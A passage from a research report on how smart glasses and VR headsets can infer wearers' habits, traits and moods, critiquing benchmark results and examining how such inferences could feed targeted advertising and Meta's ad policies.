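The first two question counts are derived from the published percentages. For EgoLife, the researchers tested questions about only one of the six people, so the gap between the best model (45.9%) and the next (31.1%) is nine questions. EgoMemReason has two scores because questions about where the person usually does something and what they are likely to do next are scored separately.

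Scores are much higher on EgoMonth than on EgoMemReason, even for the same model. Qwen3-VL-8B got 75.4% of the habit questions right in EgoMonth, but only 40% and 42% in EgoMemReason. Much of the difference probably comes from the questions. For EgoMemReason, Wang and colleagues first gave their candidate questions to three AI models without the video and discarded those that most of the models answered correctly. After this and later checks by people, only 15% of the candidates remained.

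Chen and colleagues had people write and review their questions, but they do not describe a test without the video. One of their models, VITA-1.5, scored 78.3% on habits from only 16 frames. Sixteen frames can hardly reveal a routine that unfolds over weeks, so a model may be able to answer many of these questions from a few typical scenes or from general knowledge of how people live. The dataset may also contain more obvious habits.

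Even in EgoMonth, the best model was much worse at counting events (52.0%) than at identifying habits (84.8%). People scored 94.4% and 97.8%, respectively. A model may detect that someone buys beer but miscount whether they did so twice or ten times, which matters for any conclusion about their health. EgoMonth also includes only 16 questions about personality, of which the best model answered 13 correctly (81.3%).

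Wang and colleagues gave most models at most 1,024 frames to cover everything recorded before the question. EgoLife has roughly 44 hours of recordings for each person, so 1,024 frames spread over all of them works out to one every two and a half minutes. That can miss someone swallowing a pill, which takes a few seconds. Among the mistakes by Gemini 3 Flash that the researchers examined, 32% came from missing visual information, 32% from faulty reasoning and 28% from misread details. Stronger models released since then would probably score higher, but they still couldn't detect a pill that doesn't appear in any of their frames.

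#### How ordinary the recorded weeks were

The way a study is run affects the habits its recordings show. The EgoLife volunteers had to organise a party. If they spent a long time on something passive, such as lying down and watching TikTok, the researchers encouraged them to do something more meaningful. This made the footage more varied but interrupted what may have been one of their most regular habits. Every three hours, the researchers collected the glasses for about an hour to copy the data while the volunteers rested in their rooms.

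EgoMonth covers a longer period but much less of each day. It contains 301 hours of video from participants' recording periods totaling 1,330 days, or about 14 minutes per day. If those minutes fell at random during 16 waking hours, a pill taken once a day for 30 days would have about a 35% chance of appearing in the video at all. Chen and colleagues also removed long stationary recordings and overly monotonous activities, which again makes the videos more interesting and less typical.

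Participants filmed with phones and action cameras, not smart glasses. People who have to start a camera deliberately may be more likely to record a trip to the market than a trip to the doctor.

### Income, health, occupation and marital status

A vision-language model can also guess a trait directly from a single picture or short video, without a log. It may treat a large kitchen as a sign of high income, or a walking stick as a sign of poor health. VPI-COCO, a widely usable test, measures only whether a model will make such guesses, not whether they are correct.

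In *Who Can See Through You?* (2025), Fan, Chen and colleagues created VPI-COCO from 522 photographs in COCO, a public image collection. They used GPT-4o to select pictures that resembled social media posts and seemed to contain personal clues, and then to list what one might infer from each picture and how strong the clues were. Three older vision-language models answered between 77% and 94% of the resulting questions instead of giving a "don't know" answer.

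The table compares the strength of the clues with how often a model answered. The first column of numbers combines the counts for photographs with and without people.

| Attribute | Clues rated weak or medium | Answered, no person visible | Answered, person visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 94% | 99.4% | 96.7% |
| Marital status | 92% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Health | 84% | 94.1% | 90.1% |
| Occupation | 67% | 93.2% | 100% |

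By Fan and colleagues' definition, a weak clue is vague or common and easy to misinterpret. For income, nearly all the clues were weak or medium, yet the model almost always gave an answer. Nobody knows how many of the answers were right, because the dataset deliberately contains no facts about the photographs' owners. That protects those people's privacy, but it means that a 99% answer rate is no evidence of 99% accuracy. (The paper gives 2,709 as the number of privacy questions, but its counts of clues add up to 4,149, which it gives as the number of ordinary questions. The two may be swapped.)

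#### When the true answer is available

Zhang and colleagues did have true answers from the 58 people who supplied their videos, which were also used to test guesses about gender. The next table shows the most accurate model for each attribute. The fourth column gives that model's accuracy multiplied by the share of videos for which it gave an answer.

| Attribute | Accuracy when it answered | Said "unknown" | Correct out of all videos | Human volunteers |
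|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marital status | 88.3% | 89.6% | 9% | 47.6% |
| Occupation | 68.3% | 56.8% | 29% | 29.9% |
| Income | 58.1% | 71.0% | 17% | 22.8% |
| Education | 57.2% | 28.7% | 41% | 38.0% |

When scored on all the videos, as the volunteers were, these models guessed occupation and education about as well as the volunteers did, but were worse at marital status and income. The paper also highlights a 76.9% score for GPT-4o-mini on occupation, but that model answered only 3.5% of the time, so it was right in fewer than 3% of cases. The paper's results table lists a lower accuracy for it, 45.0%.

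A model that often answers "unknown" can still be useful to a company that profiles people. With millions of users, the company could ignore 90% of them and use only the high-confidence answers. But the 88.3% figure for marital status is based on about 53 videos, and the table has no majority baseline.

In one case, the model inferred that someone was single because no partner or relative appeared in the video, but a partner may simply not have been filmed. The model had better support for its guess that another person was an engineer, because the video showed an examination of a shopping centre's air conditioning and included a description of this as a way to deepen professional knowledge.

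The order of the frames may also contain information. When Zhang and colleagues shuffled them, accuracy fell from 72.0% to 61.1% for marital status but rose from 17.7% to 22.7% for income. Random guessing among the six income bands would be right about 17% of the time, so the model did barely better than chance on income with the frames in order, and the increase after shuffling is probably noise.

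#### Photographs that stand in for wearable video

VPI-COCO contains ordinary photographs, and most of the videos from Zhang and colleagues show people from an onlooker's viewpoint. *Auditing M-LLMs for Privacy Risks* (2025) uses invented social media profiles with text and pictures, on which the top scores were 78.4 out of 100 for occupation and 64.5 for hobbies. The answers are probably easier to find in these profiles than in real ones, because an invented person has no life beyond the clues in the profile.

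Even research on smart glasses uses such substitutes. *SAGE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured heat and speed on a real pair of glasses, but tested privacy on material from Reddit and on images of signs, documents and infographics.

This could make the risk look larger or smaller. People choose what to post, and a good photograph is easier to interpret than a blurred view of a worktop. But glasses can record things that few people would post, such as a payslip or the label on a medicine bottle. A week of video also gives a model many chances to find one decisive clue.

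### Why an assistant needs the same log

Yang and colleagues designed EgoLife for an assistant that wearers could ask how much water they drank today, who last used the scissors, or what they need to buy. To answer the question about water, the system has to log every drink, and the same log would show how much alcohol the wearer drinks.

*EgoSelf* (2026) presents an assistant that adapts to its user. It extracts events from 30-second clips of the EgoLife recordings and connects them in a graph of people, objects and interactions. From this history, it learns what a particular person tends to do. Such an assistant might learn that its owner avoids meat and use this to suggest dinner. A food advertiser would want the same information (the section on profiling and targeted advertising covers such uses).

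The log can also be kept after the video is deleted. At 50 words for each 30-second caption, the 44 hours of EgoLife video per person would produce about 270,000 words, which fit in less than two megabytes. Limited storage is a good reason to keep text instead of video on glasses. Among the 12 products in *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (Yuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), those with published storage capacities have between 32 and 128 gigabytes. Deleting the footage would protect bystanders' faces and the look of the wearer's home, but log entries such as "took two tablets, 8:10" would remain.

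Some memory features can work without a complete log. An assistant could save where the wearer parked only when asked, and delete it after the drive home. Questions the wearer did not anticipate are harder, because an assistant can only help find lost scissors if it recorded them before they were lost. Yuan and colleagues list lifelong personalised memory among the open problems for AI glasses, so the research systems described here are not evidence that current products keep a complete log.

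Errors matter more once a system stores them. Zhang, Chen and Liu (2026), in *From Seeing to Acting*, point out that a false memory can affect the wearer long after the original observation. If the assistant wrongly reports that its owner has taken a pill, the owner has a chance to notice, but an insurer that received the same entry would not.

### Asking the wearer

Few studies check inferred habits with the person who wore the camera. In EgoMonth, annotators wrote the questions and decided on the answers, which had to follow from the video alone. Three other people then scored 97.8% on the habit questions, so the answers are clear to someone who watches the footage. But if a participant filmed only the mornings when they had time for breakfast, viewers could all agree that the participant usually eats breakfast, even if they usually skip it.

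Eating studies often lack a reliable record of when people ate. According to *Automatic, wearable-based, in-field eating detection approaches for public health research*, ten of 40 studies relied on wearable cameras and had researchers mark when the person was eating. Some of the cameras took only one picture a minute, so a snack could begin and end between pictures. Two of the 40 studies asked people at the time whether they were really eating or drinking.

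There is even less evidence on traits. In *Through Their Eyes* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 17 people described their experiences with models that analyse pictures and videos. One said a model had wrongly identified them as an engineer. Interviews like these can reveal such mistakes but can't show how common they are.

Wearers' own accounts can also be wrong, since people forget snacks and may not admit to smoking. Five of the studies in the eating review therefore combined a food diary with a motion sensor and a camera on a smartwatch. In a comparable test for smart glasses, people would record normally for several months, then report whether they had each habit the system had inferred or ruled out.

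## Combining sensors and making the inference live

A headset can record a wearer's gaze, face, hands and head movements at the same time, so a program can combine them. Adding a sensor helps if guesses based on it are wrong about different people than guesses based on the others. Suppose three programs, using gaze, hands and posture respectively, each guess gender correctly for 70% of people. The majority guess is right for 78% of people if the programs' mistakes are independent, but still only 70% if all three misread the same people.

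*VR ProfiLens* (Jarin, Figueira and colleagues, 2026) tested single sensors and combinations of them on 20 people in virtual reality. Body motion alone predicted gender with an F1 score of 65% to 94%, depending on the app, and adding gaze improved this by almost nothing. The study covers far more attributes than most, but 20 people are too few to establish how well these predictions would work on other people.

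### Ten apps and four kinds of data

The participants were 11 men and 9 women aged 20 to 40, all with a graduate-level education and an academic interest in computing or electrical engineering. They wore a Meta Quest Pro and used ten popular apps, including the social platform VRChat, the flight simulator X-Plane 11, the rhythm game Beat Saber and the archery game Elven Assassin. These were ordinary consumer apps, unlike the special games some earlier researchers had built to draw out personal information.

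The researchers used no camera images. They collected the abstracted data that apps can receive from the headset:

- body motion, meaning the position and rotation of the headset and two controllers, and the speed of the controllers;
- gaze, as the position and rotation of each eye;
- the position and rotation of 26 joints in each hand;
- 64 scores for facial movements, such as puffing a cheek or raising the chin.

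Each person provided five to six minutes of each kind of data per app, or three to four hours in total. They used each app first with controllers and then with bare hands, so the hand data and the body-motion data come from different parts of the session.

The researchers used survey responses on 48 attributes as the correct answers. They modelled 29 of these attributes, dropping those with few responses and those where everyone gave the same answer. The researchers cut the recordings into one-second pieces and calculated each signal's maximum, minimum, mean, median and standard deviation in each piece, which gave 165 numbers per second for body motion. They then trained separate models to predict each attribute from these statistics.

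The researchers kept the tests person-disjoint by dividing the 20 people into five groups of four, training on four groups and testing on the fifth, and repeating this until they had tested every group. They scored each one-second piece separately. The table gives the F1 scores for gender as percentages, with averages across the seven types of activity in the last row.

| Activity | Body motion | Hands | Face | Gaze | Body and face | Body, face and gaze |
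|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialising | 85 | 73 | 68 | 63 | 90 | 90 |
| Flying | 65 | 75 | 78 | 62 | 75 | 75 |
| Shooting | 90 | 61 | 70 | 62 | 91 | 91 |
| Rhythm game | 94 | 75 | 70 | 66 | 90 | 90 |
| Handling objects | 75 | 75 | 72 | 55 | 80 | 84 |
| Walking like a gorilla | 78 | 87 | 65 | 61 | 81 | 82 |
| Archery | 92 | 67 | 71 | 58 | 86 | 85 |
| Average | 83 | 73 | 71 | 61 | 85 | 85 |

In their text, Jarin and colleagues report scores of 49% to 60% for gaze, slightly below those in their table for gender. Gaze was the weakest of the four sources in both sets of figures. They estimate that adding gaze to body motion and facial expressions raised scores by 2 to 5 points in some types of app. For gender, it raised the score by four points in one activity and one point in another, and lowered it in a third.

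### Much of the gender result is height

The most informative measure for gender was the highest position of the headset, which is roughly the wearer's standing height. In the rhythm game, where people stand, the program estimated height to within five centimetres every time and scored 94% for gender. In the flight simulators, where people sit, it estimated height that closely 44% of the time and scored 65% for gender.

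Height alone would distinguish men from women nearly as well as body motion, which averaged an F1 score of 83%. If men are on average 13 centimetres taller than women, and heights within each sex have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres, the best height cut-off classifies about 82% of people correctly. F1 and accuracy are different measures, so this comparison is only approximate.

Glasses can estimate the wearer's height only if they track their own position relative to the floor. Project Aria's two tracking cameras help with this, but simple camera glasses may have only one camera and a motion sensor. The distance between a headset's controllers also gives a rough estimate of the wearer's arm span, and glasses have no controllers. The result therefore applies more directly to headsets than to glasses.

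Tricomi, Nenna and colleagues (2022), in *You Can't Hide Behind Your Headset*, had already warned about headset height, which changes with shoes and posture. They recorded 34 people using an everyday augmented-reality app on Microsoft's HoloLens and 35 people steering a robot remotely in virtual reality. The participants walked, searched, typed or operated controls under different levels of mental load. The researchers used head movements from both headsets, plus controller and eye movements where available, to recognise individuals and infer their age and gender.

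Before training, Tricomi and colleagues looked for signals that might reflect the recording session rather than lasting traits of the person, and removed their effect. They concluded that profiling was feasible in both settings. Removing such effects matters most for recognising individuals, since someone may wear different shoes the next day. Height is a real clue to gender, but a program that depends on it can fail when the wearer sits down.

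### Stress, alcohol and caffeine

Some other scores in VR ProfiLens look as impressive. Body motion predicted stress with an F1 score of 81% to 90%, and facial expressions with 82% to 94%. Jarin and colleagues do not report majority baselines, but they list how many people gave each answer, which is enough to calculate the baselines.

They also do not specify whether F1 is for one answer or averaged over both. The last two columns of this table give the majority baseline for each interpretation, excluding people who did not respond.

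| Attribute | Answers | F1 from body motion | Baseline, F1 for the common answer | Baseline, average over both answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 11 men, 9 women | 65–94% | 71% | 35% |
| Stress | 13 yes, 4 no | 81–90% | 87% | 43% |
| Alcohol | 12 no or occasionally, 6 yes | 59–71% | 80% | 40% |
| Caffeine | 12 moderate, 7 high | 58–77% | 77% | 39% |

If F1 refers to the more common answer, body motion did slightly worse on stress than always answering "yes", averaging 86% across the activities when that answer would score 87%. The alcohol scores would all be below the baseline, and the best caffeine score would only equal it. Hand movements reached 85% for caffeine in the shooting game, but no single sensor got above 78% for alcohol.

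F1 seems more likely to be an average over both answers, though. Of the 20 participants, 14 described themselves as confident problem-solvers, and predictions of this from gaze scored 41% to 53% across the seven activities. If F1 referred only to the common answer, a coin toss would score 58%, better than gaze in every activity. Always answering "confident" would score 41% if F1 is an average, which fits the results much better.

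On this reading, the stress scores are well above the baseline, but they depend on very few people, because only four participants reported no stress. When the program judged one of them, its training data included at most three others. With 165 measures to choose from, it is easy to find something that four people have in common. For example, they might all have been used to virtual reality, and body motion also predicted that familiarity fairly well.

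The stress label is also a single answer about the whole study, so it cannot confirm that the program detected stress at a particular moment.

It is hard to see why a few minutes of archery would reveal someone's alcohol or caffeine habits. Age or gender could provide an indirect link, but the results could also be due to chance, since the smaller group had six people for alcohol and seven for caffeine.

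### What 20 people can show

Each test group had only four people, so misclassifying one person throughout lowers accuracy in that test by about 25 percentage points. The thousands of one-second pieces do not help, because a woman who is taller than most of the men is taller in every piece. If a program classifies 17 of 20 people correctly, its success rate on similar people could plausibly be from 62% to 97%.

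The study also produced 1,218 scores, by applying four kinds of data and two combinations to 29 attributes in seven types of activity. With so many scores, some would be high by luck, and the tables don't show how much the scores varied between test groups. The researchers also compared several types of model and chose among them based on performance. If they used the same 20 people for this comparison, it would have raised the scores a little.

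Some of the combined results are hard to explain except as noise or mistakes. In the shooting game, inferring weight scored 80% with body motion and 45% with facial expressions, but only 40% with both. Adding gaze to the combination lowered the score for motion sickness in six of the seven activities, by as much as 18 points. For physical fitness, the row for all three sensors is identical to the row for gaze alone, which is probably a copying error.

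Jarin and colleagues convert the F1 scores into risk levels. A score of 80% or more is rated high or very high risk, 70% to 80% moderately high, 50% to 70% moderate, and below 50% low. These levels don't account for the baseline, the sample size or how harmful the disclosure would be, so inferring that someone is "organised" can be rated riskier than inferring their ethnicity. The researchers also link the attributes to possible misuse, including advertising (covered in the section on profiling and targeted advertising).

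The study gives good reason to doubt that abstracted data are harmless. An app that knows where the headset and controllers are can measure the user's height and arm length. The results for stress, alcohol and caffeine would need to be replicated with several hundred people.

A second camera can add more than gaze did in VR ProfiLens if it records something the first cannot. EMOShip, the system by Zhao and colleagues, combined images of the eye with images of the scene in front of the wearer. VR ProfiLens did not give its models data on what people were looking at, which may have limited what gaze could add.

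### Pooling guesses over time

A device that someone wears every day can also make the same guess again and again. Suppose a program guesses gender from short windows of recording and is right 60% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that most of 25 guesses are right is:

P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 13 to 25 ≈ 0.85

k is the number of correct guesses, and C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose which of the 25 guesses are correct. The majority is right 68% of the time with five windows and 98% of the time with 101. A program that is barely useful on a single window would become very accurate after a few minutes.

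This works only if the program has an independent chance of being right on each window. Suppose instead that it is right on every window for 60% of people and wrong on every window for the other 40%. The majority of its guesses is then right for 60% of people, whether it makes 25 guesses or a million.

Pooling can even make the result worse. If the program is right in 80% of windows for half of the wearers and in 40% for the other half, it is right 60% of the time overall. After a majority vote over 25 windows, it is right about nearly everyone in the first half but only 15% of the second half, so the average falls to 58%. A company might also mistake the large majority of wrong guesses about each misread person for strong evidence.

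Real recordings are probably somewhere in between, and a standard formula gives a feel for the difference. If any two windows from the same person have a correlation of ρ between their errors, n windows are worth roughly this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.2, 25 windows are worth about four independent ones, and 300 are worth about five. Five minutes of one-second guesses would then be hardly better than 25 seconds. Recordings from different days and activities should help more, because a posture or room that causes wrong guesses in one recording may be absent from another. But any errors caused by the wearer's height, hands or habitual eye movements would persist, because these stay the same across recordings.

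Li and colleagues built EgoPrivacy, a benchmark for guessing attributes from first-person video, and tested combining the predictions from clips they knew came from the same person. This improved the results for gender but lowered most of the other first-person results. This may be because the models often made the same mistake about a person from clip to clip.

VR ProfiLens counts each second separately, so it does not report a score for the seconds combined. Someone with the whole recording would naturally combine them. Combining them could raise the scores if the mistakes are scattered, but would change little if the mistakes are concentrated in a few tall women and short men.

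Pooling recordings also requires knowing that they come from the same wearer, which an account normally establishes. Pooling works better for gender and age than for emotion, because the attribute must stay the same across recordings. Averaging emotion estimates over a whole evening could turn an argument and a reconciliation into a neutral mood.

### What "real time" requires

A guess about gender does not have to be live, because the answer is unlikely to change from day to day. The glasses could store the data and upload them while charging overnight. A live guess is more useful for things that change quickly, such as emotion or attention, especially if an app is designed to react to them.

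A live program has to process recordings at least as fast as they arrive, or a backlog builds up. It also has to produce each result before the information is out of date. The delay comes from collecting enough data to fill a time window, sending the data to wherever the program runs, and calculating the result. A longer window gives the program more evidence but makes it slower to detect a change.

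EmoGaze, Shen and colleagues' system for inferring emotion from tiny eye movements, uses one-second windows. An Android phone takes 38.5 milliseconds to process each window, from the eye images to the final answer, so it can easily keep up. Most of the delay comes from waiting for the window to fill.

By contrast, Jammot and colleagues' main analysis of egoEMOTION summarised each film clip or activity as a whole, so the program could not identify an emotion until the task had ended. Processing the eye video took about two hours per participant, although the recordings averaged about 69 minutes, including the questionnaires and the neutral videos between tasks. If the software processed all of this, it handled roughly 100 images a second, while the two eye cameras together produced 180. Faster software could shorten the processing, but the published accuracy was measured with the slower version.

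#### How EMO saves time

Wu, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *EMO*, designed their system to recognise emotions on the eyewear itself. An earlier system, Eyemotion, managed only 0.58 images a second on the same Qualcomm test board, or one image every 1.7 seconds. EMO reached 12.8 images a second by avoiding unnecessary work:

1. It skips some images altogether. Expressions usually last at least three-quarters of a second, which is more than 22 images at the camera's 30 images a second, so the program can skip up to ten without missing much.
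2. It shrinks each remaining image to 64 by 64 pixels and runs it through the first seven layers of a neural network, which takes 45 milliseconds.
3. It spends another 15 milliseconds comparing the result with the last image it fully analysed. If the two are similar enough, it repeats the previous answer and stops.
4. Otherwise, it runs the rest of the network, which takes 95 milliseconds, and compares the result with a stored example of each emotion from the same wearer.

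An image that takes the shortcut needs 60 milliseconds, while a full analysis needs 155. The shortcut applied up to 77% of the time, which gives an average of:

0.77 × 60 + 0.23 × 155 ≈ 82 milliseconds

That is about 12 images a second, close to the measured speed. The shortcut lowered accuracy by less than five percentage points, to 72.2%.

The stored examples come from a 70-second set-up in which the wearer makes a face for each of seven emotions, ten seconds at a time. This relies on posed expressions resembling real ones. Wu and colleagues also tested how well EMO catches brief expressions by having one volunteer act surprised 100 times. The system missed 4% of the images labelled as surprise. The test shows that EMO is fast enough to catch a short expression, but a person acting surprised for a camera is an easy case.

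### Battery life

EMO drew 1.8 watts on the Qualcomm board and used 16.2% of its processor and 73 megabytes of memory. On a second board it drew 1.6 watts. These figures cover only emotion recognition. Wu and colleagues left out the camera, reasoning that eye tracking would keep it running anyway.

Their prototype was a helmet with a 185 watt-hour battery, which could supply 1.8 watts for more than 100 hours. Glasses have room for only a small fraction of that capacity. The recognition alone would drain a one watt-hour battery in about 33 minutes. Newer chips should need less power for the same calculations, so this figure is out of date for current glasses.

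A device can save a lot of computation by checking less often. An app that needs to know only whether the wearer had a bad afternoon could analyse one second in every minute and do about a sixtieth of the work. Shen and colleagues similarly suggest switching off EmoGaze's eye cameras when the wearer is running or in bright sunlight. This would save power and avoid some false readings, but the gaps could bias the record, since running can affect how someone feels.

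### Dividing the work between glasses, phone and cloud

In EmoGaze, the glasses only film the eyes, crop the pictures and send them to a phone over a direct Wi-Fi connection or a cable. One of the phone's specialised processors finds the pupils, and the phone then calculates the emotion.

The system used 4.2% of the phone's main processor and 125 megabytes of memory. The 4.2% may understate the total work, because the specialised processor handles the images. Shen and colleagues do not report how long the batteries last. The phone does the calculations instead of the glasses, but the glasses have to transmit video continuously.

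Two eye cameras, each taking 500 pictures a second at 640 by 360 pixels and one byte per pixel, would produce about 1.8 gigabits of uncompressed video every second. Cropping and compression reduce this. If the glasses found the pupils themselves and sent only two coordinates per eye, at four bytes each, they would transmit just 64 kilobits a second, nearly 30,000 times less than the uncompressed video. However, they would have to analyse 1,000 pictures a second, which also takes power. The best way to divide the work between the glasses and the receiving device depends on whether analysis or transmission uses more power, which has to be measured on real glasses.

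Shen and colleagues rule out the cloud because internet delays are unpredictable, which they argue would spoil the measurement of movements lasting a few milliseconds. This argument is not entirely convincing, because if the glasses timestamp each picture, a late arrival delays the answer but does not change the measured movement. The volume of data is a better reason to keep this kind of processing nearby. An extra second of delay would rarely matter when inferring a mood that lasts several minutes.

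Inferences from the outward camera are harder to run on the glasses because the models are much larger. The smaller version of VideoLLaMA2, which guessed gender best in EgoPrivacy, has 7 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up about 7 gigabytes of memory, more than half of the 12 gigabytes in the phone that Shen and colleagues used. The larger version would need about 72 gigabytes, so it would have to run on a server.

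The choice between processing on the phone and on a server also affects who can see the data. If the phone infers the emotion and deletes the pictures, a server might receive only the word "angry". If the server infers the emotion, it needs the pictures or a processed version of them. The section on technical protections covers ways to hide information before it leaves the device. Processing on the phone keeps the pictures private, but an app can still send the inferred emotion to someone else.

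### A live system makes many more mistakes

A program that runs continuously makes more errors in total. EmoGaze correctly recognised 73.9% of samples, averaged across emotions, when it had no data from the person being tested. At the same accuracy in everyday life, one guess per second over 12 hours would produce 43,200 guesses, more than 11,000 of them wrong. Its accuracy would probably be lower, because none of its four emotion categories is neutral.

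Rare events are especially difficult to infer. Suppose the wearer is angry for ten minutes of a 12-hour day, and a program detects 90% of the angry seconds but also reports anger in 2% of the others. It would correctly identify 540 seconds of anger and add 852 false ones, so about three in five reports would be wrong. Requiring several angry seconds in a row would remove many of the scattered mistakes, but it would not help if the wearer squinted into the sun for ten minutes and the program labeled every second as anger.

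## Profiling and targeted advertising

Showing an ad to the wrong person costs very little, so an advertiser can profit from guesses too unreliable for most other purposes. Meta already uses people's conversations with its AI assistant to choose their ads, including those held through its glasses. As far as is publicly known, no maker of glasses or headsets chooses ads based on a wearer's gaze or inferred mood.

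### From a guess to an ad

Suppose a pair of glasses often records its wearer lacing up running shoes. An advertising system could use this as follows:

1. **Attribute:** A program stores a guess with a probability, such as "runs regularly, 70%".
2. **Audience segment:** The system adds everyone above a chosen probability to a group that advertisers can select, such as people interested in fitness.
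3. **Bid or recommendation:** When the wearer opens an app with space for an ad, advertisers' software bids for the space. The bid depends on how likely this person is to buy and how much a sale is worth. A social network also uses such predictions to rank the posts in a feed.
4. **Response:** The system records whether the person clicks, buys something or scrolls past.
5. **Updated profile:** The response changes the probability, and the next ad depends on the new number.

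The ad doesn't have to appear on the glasses. Someone whose glasses have no display probably still looks at Instagram on their phone.

Companies can trade segments more easily if they use the same names for them. The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), an industry body, publishes a standard list of audience categories through its Tech Lab. VR ProfiLens, by Jarin and colleagues, checked which of the 29 attributes it tried to infer appear in this list and in Meta's documentation for advertising in virtual reality. It counted nine in the IAB list: gender, age, marital status, eyesight, physical fitness, alcohol consumption, caffeine consumption, experience with shooting, and tolerance of violence. The first three are also in Meta's documentation.

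Stress, anxiety, ethnicity and the personality traits are marked as belonging to neither. But Jarin and colleagues compared mainly the demographic categories. The IAB's lists of interests and purchase intentions have over 1,400 more entries, of which they included only a few.

An advertiser may not need a named segment. A company with both sensor data and sales records could train a model to predict purchases directly, and the model might use signs of stress without anyone labelling a customer as stressed. Jarin and colleagues also warn that advertisers could profile people from sensor data themselves, which would save them the cost of a platform's targeting service. The study did not look for companies doing either of these things.

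Guessing a wearer's age or gender would add little to what some companies already know. Meta asks for a date of birth when someone creates an account, and Google requires an adult's account to set up its glasses. Guessing gender from eye movements with 65% accuracy is of little use if the wearer has already entered it in a form. The guess is more useful to a small game developer without such records. A large platform would probably find it more useful to learn things that users don't enter in forms, such as what caught their attention in a shop.

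### Why a weak guess can pay

Suppose 5% of people have a trait that makes them likely customers, and a program can detect it with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity. It then flags 80% of the people with the trait, but also 20% of those without it. Among 10,000 wearers, 500 have the trait and the program flags 400 of them. It also flags 1,900 of the other 9,500. The share of flagged people who really have the trait is:

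400 / (400 + 1,900) ≈ 17%

So about 83% of the flagged people are misclassified. But the trait is 3.5 times as common among them as among all wearers, which can be enough to make an unprofitable campaign profitable. The assumptions for the next table are that an ad costs one cent per person, that 1% of people with the trait buy the product after seeing it, that nobody else does, and that each sale earns $15 before advertising costs.

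| | Ad shown to everyone | Ad shown to flagged people |
|---|---|---|
| People who see it | 10,000 | 2,300 |
| People with the trait | 500 | 400 |
| Cost of the ads | $100 | $23 |
| Sales | 5 | 4 |
| Profit or loss | −$25 | +$37 |

The advertiser gives up one sale and saves $77. It never has to find out which of the 2,300 people the program got wrong.

The advantage is smaller for common traits. If half of all wearers are women and a program guesses gender with 65% accuracy for both sexes, women are only 1.3 times as common among the people it labels as women as among all wearers. The advantage also disappears if the guess is expensive. In the example, the campaign would lose money if the segment cost the advertiser more than about 1.6 cents extra per person.

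Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield (2019), in *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling?*, tested more than 90 audience segments from 19 data brokers, which inferred people's attributes largely from their web browsing. Compared with choosing people at random, the segments improved the chance of reaching someone with the desired attribute by between 0% and 77%. The researchers concluded that many segments were not worth their price. A company that makes glasses with cameras or eye tracking would not have to buy the data, so it could profit from guesses too weak to be worth buying from a broker.

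#### Why wrong labels persist

People's responses to ads correct the profile only slowly. Suppose 2% of people with the trait click on the ad, compared with 0.5% of people without it. If a flagged person clicks, the probability that they have the trait rises from 17% to about 46%. If they ignore the ad, it falls by only about 0.2 percentage points, because nearly everyone ignores the ad whether or not they have the trait. It would take about 90 ignored ads to return the estimate to the original 5%, even if each response counted as independent evidence.

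One accidental click can outweigh dozens of ignored ads. People the program failed to flag never see the ad, so their responses cannot correct the mistake.

### Do ads matched to personality or mood sell more?

The best-known evidence that ads work better when they match people's personalities comes from *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion* (Matz, Kosinski and colleagues, 2017), which reports three Facebook campaigns. Facebook did not let advertisers select people by personality, so the researchers targeted people who had liked pages associated with high or low extraversion or openness. In one campaign, women saw ads for a beauty retailer written for either extraverts or introverts. Across the three campaigns, matching ads led to up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than ads that did not match.

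Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) object that this was not a properly randomised experiment. Facebook's software learns who responds to each ad and shows it to more people like them. The two versions of an ad could therefore have reached different kinds of women within the same audience, which could explain some or all of the difference in sales. There were also few purchases, the outcome that mattered most. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people but led to only 390 purchases.

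Even if the effect is real, advertisers would gain little from unreliable guesses about personality. Suppose a matching ad sells 50% better than a mismatched one, and half of all people are extraverts. Choosing between the two versions at random would produce 1.25 times the sales of always showing people the mismatched ad. Knowing everyone's personality would raise this to 1.5 times, a 20% improvement over random choice. A program that was right 60% of the time would reach 1.3 times, a 4% improvement. The one test of personality prediction with smart glasses did no better than its baseline for extraversion, so it gives no reason to expect even a 4% gain.

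Tailoring a message doesn't always make it more persuasive. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) had GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, write political messages for an experiment with 8,587 people. The messages were persuasive, but those tailored to a person's characteristics were not significantly more persuasive than the others. The result may not apply to product advertising.

Much of the research on mood concerns the programme around an ad. Kamins, Marks and Skinner (1991) found that viewers of a sad television programme responded better to a sad commercial than to a happy one, while viewers of a happy programme responded better to a happy commercial. An advertiser can use this by choosing the programme, without measuring anyone's emotions. An eye camera would be justified only if inferred mood improved sales beyond what the programme, the time of day and the person's past purchases already allow,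 and none of these experiments tested whether it does.

### What company policies permit

#### Conversations with Meta AI

Since 16 December 2025, Meta has used people's interactions with its AI features to personalise their posts and ads in most regions. When it announced the change, Meta (2025) gave the example of someone who chats about hiking and then sees hiking groups or ads for boots. The change applies to text and voice, and Roytburg (2025) reported for Fortune that it includes conversations on the Ray-Ban Display glasses.

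According to Open Terms Archive's *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, a wearer's interactions with the AI include prompts, the AI's responses, requested actions and feedback. Facebook also records what other people tell the AI about a user. A person's WhatsApp conversations with Meta AI affect ads on their other accounts only if they have linked the accounts.

Meta promises not to base ads on what people tell the AI about their health, religion, philosophy, politics, race, ethnicity, sexual orientation or trade union membership. The promise does not cover gender, age, mood, personality, income or most everyday habits. The boundaries of the protected subjects are also unclear. Someone who asks their glasses which bread is gluten-free may have coeliac disease or may be cooking for a guest, and Meta has to decide whether the conversation is about health.

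#### Photos and videos from Meta's glasses

Meta told Engadget that it does not use the content of wearers' photos and videos to choose ads, even if they turn on cloud storage. But Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* distinguishes these from the pictures the glasses take when someone asks the AI about a scene. Meta stores those pictures, and contractors may view and label them to train its AI. According to The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), one setting, "Store visual data from AI experiences", controls storage, human review and training.

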